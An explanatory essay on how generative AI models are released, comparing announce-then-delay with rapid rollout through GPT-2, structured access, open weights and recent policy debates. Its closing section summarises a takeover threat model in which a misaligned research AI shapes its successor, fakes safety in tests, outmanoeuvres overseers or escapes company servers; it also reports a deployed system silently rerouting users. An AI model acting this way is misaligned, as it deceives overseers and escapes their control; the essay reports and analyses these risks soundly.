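# Announcing and delaying versus releasing quickly: how the release of generative AI models affects outside developers

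## What a model release consists of

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek train the best-known ones. Far more people build things with models they did not train. For example, a firm adds a chatbot to its website, a hobbyist teaches an image model to draw in one illustrator's style, or an academic examines a model's internals to see how it works. What these outside developers can do depends on how and when the company that trained the model releases it. Some companies show a new model and hold it back for weeks or months, while others open it to everybody immediately. People have argued over the choice since 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, and at first withheld the larger versions.

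The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. The definition has to be broad because companies use the word "release" for providing very different things.

### The parts of a model

The most important part of a model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. There are often many billions of them, and the model produces an output by doing arithmetic on the request with these numbers. Anyone who has the weights, a fairly short piece of code to run them and suitable hardware can use the model without anything further from the company that trained it.

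Besides the weights, a company can publish or withhold other materials. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts them by use. Documentation, evaluation results and the training data help outsiders judge a model's risks. Training code, settings and a technical paper on the training run help them reproduce the model. The groups overlap, since reproducing a model exactly also requires its original training data. Companies withhold data because of copyright, consent and privacy concerns, and training code because they fear competition and misuse.

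Most models that the press calls "open source" are released without the training data or the training code. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer the term "open-weight" for a model whose weights anyone can download. For its Llama models, for example, Meta publishes the weights and the code to run them but not the training code, and its licence restricts what users may do.

Separately from which files it releases, a company decides what outsiders may do with the model. It can let them query the model (send it a request and get an output) but not alter it. It can let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Or it can let them modify the model however they like and pass on the result. Much of the querying goes through an application programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model without anyone typing into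 a chat window.

### Four dates under one word

When a newspaper reports that a company "released" a model in June, the date could refer to any of four events.

The earliest step is first internal use, when the company's own staff start working with the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while its training was finishing. The internal version can also differ from the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request.

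The announcement usually comes next, when the company first shows or describes the model in public, whether or not outsiders can use it. Public hosted access begins when anyone can use the model on the company's servers through an app or an API, perhaps for a fee. If the company publishes the weights, it does so last.

Staff at a company start using Heron, an invented model, on 10 January. The company announces it on 1 June, opens an app and an API on 4 June, and publishes the weights on 1 December. Hosted access comes three days after the announcement, which most people would call quick. A programmer who wants to run Heron on a law firm's own computers waits 183 days from the announcement. The company's staff have the model 145 days before the general public does.

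The gap between announcement and access depends partly on when the company chooses to announce. If it had announced Heron on 1 February and changed nothing else, the wait for hosted access would have been 123 days. Heron would then look like a clear case of a model announced and held back, even though outsiders would have got it on the same day. A short gap may therefore mean that a company moved fast, or only that it waited longer to announce the model.

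The time between announcing a model and releasing its weights varies widely. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, measured this delay for five models. It was 264 days for the largest version of GPT-2 and eleven days for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 with hosted access from the start. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had no delay. Commey chose the five models to show the range, so they don't indicate the typical delay.

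Commey also wants release records to include the date when a given user can run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) for Kimi K3, so a small clinic could not run it on the day the weights appeared. The smaller gpt-oss model, by contrast, fits in 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Six levels of access

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, placed the ways of releasing a model on a six-level gradient. The examples in the table date from 2018 to 2022, the period of that survey.

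| Level | What outsiders can do | What the company can still control or revoke | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read a paper or look at chosen samples, if the company publishes any | Everything, including whether anyone knows the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Use whatever the company has opened so far | The timetable, and every part still unopened | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into an app or website and get outputs | Filters, accounts, records of use, the model itself | Midjourney |
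| API | Send requests from their own software and build products on the answers; sometimes fine-tune | The same, plus rate limits and each customer's access key | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, inspect, fine-tune, compress and copy the model on their own machines | The licence and any future versions, but no copy already downloaded | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and study the training data or repeat the training | As for downloadable models | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

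"Staged" doesn't fit well in this list because it describes a timetable for moving between levels, while the other five levels describe what access outsiders have. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their version of the scale and split the API level in two, according to whether customers can only query the model or also fine-tune it. They also place BLOOM, a language model that Solaiman counts as fully open, one step lower because its licence restricts use.

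Whether an API offers fine-tuning matters to anyone who wants to adapt a model. With a fine-tuning API, customers supply their own examples and the provider trains the model on its own servers, so customers get an altered model without holding its weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this captures most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor use and cut customers off. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the technical point holds.

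A company can also gate access at several of these levels by admitting only people it has approved. Gating works fairly well for a hosted model, because the company can close an account, but badly for downloads, because any approved person can share the files. A hosted model's weights can also leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did twelve days after its hosted release in 2022.

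The largest difference on the scale is between API access and a downloadable model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that an API provider can block a user at any time and change the model without notice. This control improves safety when the user is a fraudster, but it is a business risk for a small company whose product depends on the model behaving consistently. A downloaded copy stays the same version for as long as its owner keeps it.

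### Why nobody can recall published weights

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of use, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. All of these depend on requests passing through the host's servers. Downloaded weights can run offline on the owner's machine, where the company that trained them has no way to switch them off. For this reason, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publication as irreversible and concludes that developers have to rely entirely on the checks they make beforehand.

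The company still has some influence. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues note is a real obstacle for casual users. Determined users will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The company can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make people install it, whereas anyone who runs a model as a service can fix it for all their users at once.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can never undo the release of a model's weights, whereas one that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, helped write the framework, so the point does not come only from opponents of openness.

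### What people do with the weights

Developers most often change a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples, such as several thousand medical notes, until it handles that kind of material better. Fine-tuned models are called derivative models, or forks, as are models made by merging or compressing published ones.

Fine-tuning every weight of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, requires 3.25 terabytes of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Training an adapter takes much less. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes what the model produces while leaving the original weights as they were. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in large grids, and a grid *W* of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes *W* and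 trains two narrow grids, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the model can run on *W* + *BA*. The two narrow grids hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the number in *W*. Because adapters are so small, hobbyists can train one for a single drawing style and swap it with others.

Compression reduces the hardware a model needs. A model that stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, needs two gigabytes of memory per billion weights, plus roughly a fifth more to run. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, in 8 bits or even 4. At 8 bits, the large Llama model shrinks from 810 gigabytes to 405, which still requires eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each. At 4 bits, a model with eight billion weights takes up about four gigabytes and fits on a decent laptop. Distillation, a related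 technique, trains a small model to imitate a large one. DeepSeek published distilled versions of its R1 model that run on a personal computer. Quantization and distillation can both reduce a model's quality.

People who make images and video often combine these pieces in a node-based tool. The best known is ComfyUI, a free program in which the user builds a diagram of the steps that produce a picture. Each box, or node, handles a step such as loading the weights, adding an adapter, reading the written description, or generating, enlarging or saving the image. Lines carry the output of each step to the next. Users can replace any box, write new ones, and share the diagram as a file that others can open and run. ComfyUI can also call a hosted model through an API, but that model appears as a single sealed box to which users cannot attach an adapter.

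Derivative models, adapters, tools of this kind, and the products and research that grow up around them make up a model's ecosystem.

### How "staged release" changed its meaning

In 2019, a "model release" meant publishing the model's weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, so that it could use what it learned from the smaller models to make decisions about the larger ones.

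Since then many leading companies have stopped publishing the weights of their best models, and the phrase now mostly means widening access to one model step by step. Thinking Machines describes a release that starts with API access for a limited group, expands to the general public under monitoring, and may eventually include open weights, though the company insists that the last step should not follow automatically. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would publish research papers first, then offer an API or an online demonstration, and then release the weights.

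Z.AI's GLM-5.3 went through such a sequence in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. Tse and colleagues describe the order as vetted partners, then wider access and an API, then the full weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their models most capable of security exploits, and organisations have to register to use them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent arrangement with Z.AI's temporary one.

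The two meanings of "staged release" are nearly opposite for outside developers. The 2019 method gave everyone a weaker model to keep, whereas under the newer method a few people get access to the full model that can be withdrawn. Someone who recommends staged release and cites GPT-2 as the precedent may well mean the newer method, which OpenAI did not use in 2019.

### The two strategies

The dispute is over how soon after announcing a model a company should open it to the public. In announce-then-delay, a company shows a model weeks or months before the public can use it, often while partners it has chosen already have access. In rapid public rollout, the company opens the model to the public when it announces it or within days, through an app, an API, published weights or a combination of these.

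Almost no one on either side denies that publishing weights is irreversible. They disagree about whether holding a model back achieves much if another laboratory can build its equal in a few months, and about how much outsiders lose when they have an app or an API but no weights. They also disagree about how far anyone should rely on access that a company can withdraw, or on a promise to release weights later. Supporters of delay expect defenders to use the extra time to repair software and test safeguards. Opponents doubt that defenders use the time that way, or that the defenders who need it get it. At least the company's own staff have the model during a delay, and the two sides differ over whether that head start protects the public or mainly helps the firms that have it.

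## The case for announcing a model and holding it back

Supporters of delay argue that a company should hold a model back at first because it has no remedy if it discovers a danger after publishing the weights. If it waits six months and finds nothing wrong, it has lost only the six months. Since nobody can reliably predict what people will do with a new model, supporters think the company should begin with access it can still withdraw, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use the model.

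Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that openness can be riskier for AI than for ordinary software, where it has mostly helped security. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source web browser, programmers can usually write a fix and get it to users. Flaws in a model take longer to study, the fixes are often neither simple nor easy to apply, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason not to install a corrected version. Malicious users can also fine-tune the safeguards away or train in new harmful abilities. Seger and colleagues therefore expect open weights to favour attackers more as models become more capable.

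Their recommendation is fairly modest, though. They accept that openness has done more good than harm so far, and in 2023 they thought existing models arguably didn't pose the most extreme risks. They wanted developers to recognise that some future models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe to publish once safeguards improved and society was better prepared.

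A delay helps only if somebody uses the time. The company can watch how people use a smaller or restricted version and learn what the full one is likely to do. Software firms can fix flaws that the model would help attackers find, and the public can get used to the idea that a machine may have written what they are reading. In a comment to a US government agency on open weights, OpenAI (2024) compared this to responsible disclosure, in which a security researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet for a while so that defenders can fix it.

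The comparison also explains why a company might announce a model it isn't ready to release. A water company that has never heard of a new hacking model has no particular reason to bring its repairs forward. OpenAI suggested that a developer with a dangerous model should tell infrastructure providers about it before wide release, so that they have the time and motivation to make repairs.

### GPT-2, the founding case

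When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, which ranged from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. It feared people would use the larger versions, which generally wrote more coherent text, to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media.

| 2019 | Size published | What OpenAI published with it | Credibility score, out of 10 |
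|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and a technical paper | Not in the survey |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector | 6.91 |

Four outside institutions studied the model under legal agreements, some of which took a long time to negotiate. Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's output. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre studied what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how well software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

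The credibility scores come from surveys by Cornell researchers, which Solaiman and colleagues included in their final report on GPT-2. In an earlier survey, a person picked the most readable outputs, and readers found the 355-million version's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two larger versions reached around 75 per cent, close to real *New York Times* articles. Because hand-picking hides bad outputs, the Cornell researchers ran a second survey without it. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray material such as advertisements. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added up the ratings and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10.

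The 0.19-point difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the largest produced the very best stories more often. When OpenAI released the final model, it said the small increase had made it more inclined to publish. That is reasonable, but the same figures weaken the case for releasing the 774-million-parameter model in August. The step from 355 million parameters to that model added 0.65 points, more than three times as much, and OpenAI had already published it when Cornell wrote up this survey in October. The survey also covered only one news event and measured belief in a single story, so it could not show how much cheaper the model would make a campaign of thousands of messages.

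The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary, and their text only occasionally departed from its views. Someone with the weights could therefore produce such propaganda, and fine-tuning also made the text harder for an existing detector to catch.

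OpenAI's detectors were less accurate than it thought necessary. Its simple detector told GPT-2's unrestricted output from human writing 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest, where guessing would score 50. The better detector from November reached about 95 per cent on the largest model. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. A website that receives a million human-written posts a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily if its detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, compared with 1,000 if it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent. OpenAI concluded that websites would have to combine such detectors with human judgement and other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

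Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who showed little technical understanding, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The talk had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI attributed much of the early interest to press coverage.

In November OpenAI published the full model. It cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse, the useful tools people had built with the smaller versions (such as writing aids and code completion), and what its partners had learned. By then, other groups had made their own copies of GPT-2, and larger language models had come out since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its timetable anyway to give the community a complete test case. The last months of the delay probably protected very little, and OpenAI itself acknowledged that motivated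 people could replicate such models without its help.

OpenAI never published a comparable model all at once, so the quiet nine months cannot show whether staged release worked. The delay may have prevented misuse. Or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to get convincing messages from it consistently without a person checking them. Misuse may also have happened where OpenAI could not see it. Governments and sophisticated criminal groups had the most resources and motive to exploit the model, and they do not plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with language models including GPT-2, and said that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking such groups.

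OpenAI had also hoped that the public would become more sceptical of what it read during the delay, but did not measure whether this happened. The episode shows that a company can withhold a model, let outsiders study it, publish the results and then release it as planned. That was worth establishing, even though it doesn't show how much harm the delay prevented.

### GPT-3 and structured access

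In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for its research. Few organisations could run such large models themselves, so an API would let smaller businesses use them. OpenAI could also restrict access if the model turned out to have harmful applications.

OpenAI listed its commercial reason first, so it is hard to say how far safety drove the decision. Still, it opened the API as a private trial and reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It said it would cut off customers whose products harassed people or spread spam. Outside developers could build on a much stronger model than GPT-2, but only if OpenAI approved their product.

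*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this arrangement into a general theory. Under structured access, people use an AI system through an interaction that its developer controls, without getting enough information to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access uses two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. The developer can build them into the model, for example by training it to avoid certain outputs, or into the surrounding procedures, by vetting customers and limiting their requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy without the restrictions.

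The theory depends on a model being both a file that a company can publish and a tool that people can use. If a company can only choose which files to publish, users get either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers found this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users couldn't run the chatbot at all unless they found a substitute for that code online, and those who did had the whole chatbot.

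An API lets a company allow some uses of a model and forbid others. OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 to extract keywords, banned its use for spam, and decided case by case on uses involving social media posts. It wanted to keep developers from building an open-ended chatbot, but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. OpenAI could also revise these rules as it learned more.

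By this standard GPT-2's release was not structured access, and Shevlane calls it selective disclosure. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it freely. Supporters of structured access therefore cannot cite GPT-2's release as evidence for it.

OpenAI later offered evidence that a company hosting its own model can detect some skilled attackers. In its 2024 comment, it described working with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI would not have seen them if they had been running downloaded copies. It is unclear how much harm cutting them off prevented, since a hacker who loses one account can try another model.

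Shevlane acknowledges that structured access gives the developer a great deal of power over everyone else, but he replies that the developer need not set the rules alone. Governments could decide who gets access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or an independent body could host many developers' models and apply common standards. He also doubts that publishing a model's weights spreads power as widely as people assume, because it lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. Some technologies also mainly help those who are already powerful, as with handcuffs, which the police would still be the ones using to make arrests even if anyone could get them.

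The second point is good, but the first describes institutions that do not yet exist. OpenAI itself made the decisions about GPT-3 while selling access to it.

### Weights after a period of controlled access

More recent guidance treats controlled access as a stage that may come before the release of a model's weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists structured access or staged release among the standard ways to reduce risk. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that developers open a system in steps and monitor the effects of each step before a full release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that each further degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety, regardless of a company's ideology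 or past practice.

Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, explains what each step is for. Defenders get early access so they can find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model into protective tools, such as software that spots attacks, while vetted safety researchers examine its internals. The public uses a monitored version before the weights come out, so the company can see what misuse to expect once its controls are gone. The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

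Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model's weights immediately, should release a yellow-zone model in stages or to restricted groups, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. They would set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the modified model for everyone else.

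Supporters of delayed release mainly cite Z.AI's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (eWeek, 2026) quoted Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner has a connection to Z.AI, because Concordia AI wrote the three-zone framework with the company. Still, it is striking that companies committed to open weights now accept the case for a pause.

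How a pause should end is still unsettled. Thinking Machines says it still has to work out what evidence would justify moving to the next stage and what should stop the process. Until a company answers these questions, outside developers cannot tell a short safety check from an indefinite postponement.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the monthly benefit people lose multiplied by the number of months it lasts. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

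Suppose a company could publish a model's weights today, with a 12 per cent chance that someone uses them in an attack costing $900 million. If it waits six months, software firms repair enough flaws to cut the chance to 2 per cent. The delay reduces expected harm by 10 per cent of $900 million, or $90 million. Outside developers would have gained $10 million a month from the weights, so they lose $60 million, which leaves a net benefit of $30 million from waiting.

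If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model after three months, attackers can use that one instead. If repairs proceed at a steady pace, the chance of an attack will have fallen only to 7 per cent by then, and the delay will have prevented $45 million in expected harm. How much honest developers lose from the delay depends on whether they can use the rival's model. A licence that forbids commercial use, for example, would stop a law-abiding firm but not a criminal.

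| What happens | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival appears | $90 million | $60 million | +$30 million |
| Rival's model serves outside developers equally well | $45 million | $30 million | +$15 million |
| Outside developers can't use it, and the company waits the full six months | $45 million | $60 million | −$15 million |
| Outside developers can't use it, and the company publishes at three months | $45 million | $30 million | +$15 million |

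The delay becomes a loss only if the company keeps waiting after the protection has gone. If it has committed to the full six months, and the rival's model would be useless to outside developers, the delay is worth it on average only if the chance of a rival appearing at the halfway point is below two in three. A company willing to change its timetable does better, which is an argument for tying the delay to conditions rather than a fixed date. The calculation also assumes that firms make the repairs; if they do nothing for six months, the delay costs $60 million and prevents no harm.

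Rival models appear on roughly this timescale. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI tested models on hacking tasks and found that the best open-weight ones performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the closed models. GLM-5.3 came out a month after that analysis. Axios reported that it outscored leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on one test of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them on a test of exploiting such flaws. If a company delays a hacking model by six months, somebody else may publish an equivalent before the delay ends.

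Withholding a new model prevents little harm if it is barely better than those already public, as most are. Staged release is more valuable when models are close to a threshold where even a modest improvement could let someone do catastrophic damage. A developer has less need to release a hosted model gradually if it tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error and reliably catches misuse on its servers. Few if any developers do all of this well, so there is a case for launching the most advanced hosted models without fine-tuning or powerful add-on tools, or for limiting those features at first to a group small enough to monitor closely.

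Thinking Machines applied similar reasoning to its Inkling models. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, found that they were no more dangerous than open models people could already download, and published the weights.

The policy writer Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), proposes a comparable rule for hacking ability. He reports wide agreement that models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking skill, should not come out as soon as training ends. But he worries that a government with the power to block releases would hoard the best models. He would have public agencies set a risk threshold for finding software flaws, keep it at or above the level of the world's best open-weight model, and raise it whenever a better open-weight model appears. A company could immediately release a new model that did not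 advance that ability.

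## The case for putting a model in public hands quickly

Some people would open new models to the public sooner than Ball would, but they disagree about how to do it. OpenAI wants people to get new models early through an app or an API while it keeps the weights private. Ben Brooks, who writes on AI policy, wants companies to publish the weights of their best models, and compares relying on a hosted model to renting a plough. An argument for early access through an app or API often gives little support to publishing the weights, and vice versa.

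### Iterative deployment

Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from one to prepare the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, ties this approach to a change in how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could learn little about the leap from weaker systems, so the best preparation was to practise caution on models that didn't seem to need it, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. The company now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next model safe is to study people using the current one.

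Part of the case for quick release is that society can adapt more easily to small improvements than to large ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Our principles* (2026) that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each new level of AI ability. Small steps help only if the disruption a release causes grows faster than the size of the improvement. Suppose models improve by 12 points in a year. If disruption grows with the square of the improvement, twelve monthly releases of one point each cause 12 units of disruption, while one annual release causes 144. If disruption grows only in proportion, both schedules cause the same amount. OpenAI offers no measurement of this, though the first assumption seems more likely. A bank can tighten its identity checks each year against slightly better voice cloning, but would struggle if ten years of improvement arrived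 in a week.

Delay alone doesn't make the steps between models larger. A company that releases twelve models a year, each six months late, still gives the public twelve small steps. The adaptation argument is therefore much stronger against skipping models or saving them up than against a short, regular delay.

OpenAI also argues that real use reveals problems that tests miss. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long-running tasks saw failures that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the monitoring and then restored limited access. It takes this as support for iterative deployment, but the users were a small group inside the company. The benefit came from supervised use, which a supporter of staged release would also recommend. The Centre for Future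 Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites similar surprises, such as people getting round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, as a reason to regulate AI before deployment. Whether the public should be left to discover a fault depends on how bad it could be and whether the company can still correct it.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history. He thought its account favoured releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The contrast with GPT-2 does look exaggerated, since OpenAI published that model in four steps and studied each one. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2's weights misplaced, but says the episode helped lead OpenAI to iterative deployment.

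OpenAI's position also allows for more restraint than the slogan suggests. Altman promises to err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax limits as evidence comes in. Under the 2025 statement, some future models may go only to trusted users, or the company may release tools an AI has made but not the AI itself. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request, though in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making this the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders.

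### Brooks and the frontier behind a paywall

Iterative deployment gives outside developers early use of a model, but they depend on an owner who can still change or withdraw it. Brooks objects to that dependence. His guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), starts from two decisions made that year. OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model in half a decade, two days before GPT-5, and approved it partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. Meta, long the main American champion of open weights, delayed its largest Llama model and suggested that it might keep future models closed, citing new safety concerns. Brooks saw the companies settling, without open debate, on a rule that open models always stay behind the best closed ones.

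He concedes that open models are easier to misuse and harder to withdraw, and that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower several risks by restricting access. But restricting the model is only one way to stop an attack. Banks block suspicious payments, security firms fix software flaws, and suppliers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA control materials that could be used in weapons. If those checks work, publishing a model adds less danger than its test scores suggest.

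Brooks would therefore allow powerful open models by default. A government should restrict one only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. It should weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how certain those estimates are. He thought the evidence in 2025 did not justify restrictions, because the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages and experts disagreed about the larger dangers. He also argues that licensing and liability rules favour closed companies even when they apply to everybody. A company that controls its model can comply fairly easily, whereas an open developer may be held responsible for what other people do with their copies.

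Brooks most fears what he calls digital feudalism, an economy in which everyone rents capable AI from a few large firms. A hospital that had a model's weights could test the exact version it plans to use, retrain it for its own specialty and keep patient records on its own machines, instead of trusting a hosted model's provider to keep its promises about privacy. Brooks admits that frontier models may not stay open, because training costs so much that only firms with other profitable businesses may be willing to give the results away.

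His position allows for a short delay. If necessary, he would require developers to get an outside evaluation before publishing, share the findings with government testing bodies and document why they decided to release, all of which takes time. But he rejects a standing rule that keeps open models behind closed ones.

*Beyond the Binary* puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. It argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety, because people may discover that a model is too dangerous only after somebody misuses it. This is a serious objection to waiting for proof of harm when nobody can withdraw the product after release. Events have also weakened Brooks's factual claims more than his rule. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are the sort of specific evidence he asked for, and by his test they could justify a restriction if less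 burdensome defences can't keep up.

### Concentrated power

Dependence is more worrying when the firms and officials who control access can use that control for other purposes. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that gated releases let a few companies and US agencies decide everybody's access. One of its examples is Fable 5, the guarded version of Mythos that Anthropic opened to the public on 9 June 2026. When the system flagged a request as a possible attempt to copy its abilities into a smaller model, it passed the request to an older model without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, after researchers protested. Users without the weights could not have prevented the switch.

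The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also thinks that restricting access draws money and attention away from repairing software. The administration that ordered the screening of new models proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The complaint about priorities is fair, but a government could both restrict a model and pay for repairs. Stimson accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but expects an open equivalent within a year. Its objection is therefore to lasting restriction and doesn't necessarily rule out a delay of a few months.

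Dean Ball argues that companies would use a model like Mythos almost entirely to defend themselves, whereas governments have a legitimate interest in finding software flaws, keeping them secret and exploiting them. An agency that decides who may use the model best at finding flaws would therefore have some reason to leave the public's software insecure.

Altman presents a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and people holding that power in a decentralised way, and he prefers the second. However, OpenAI's customers only have accounts, and the company sets the price, the rules and the model version. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that Altman's principles also serve to justify the company's business decisions. Publishing a model's weights gives users more control, but Shevlane argued that owning a copy doesn't give anyone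 a say in how others use theirs.

### Why the danger may come before release

The most detailed argument against delay comes from people who think advanced AI could kill everyone. *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared around the end of June 2026 on the secondary blog of the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI. The essay presents its views as one person's own. Reletter's directory entry for the blog, *AI Futures Research Notes*, lists Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo as the blog's authors. Lifland has posted another piece from the blog under his forum name, elifland, but that is only weak evidence that he wrote this one.

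The essay considers how an AI might take power, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of a small group. In its scenario, a company trains a model that can do AI research and uses it to develop a successor before the public has access to either model. The company then releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to develop the next model, and the cycle repeats. Since the catastrophe follows a public release, the obvious precaution is to test each model and delay its release until it passes.

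According to the essay, this precaution comes too late. The model that does the research determines its successor's goals. If the first model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, the successor probably will be too. By the planned launch date, the successor might be able to appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. It might escape from the company's computers, or thieves might copy its weights and release it themselves. Rival companies and governments would also be pressing to use such a valuable model. The author concludes that people have to intervene earlier, when the company first lets a model take over its research.

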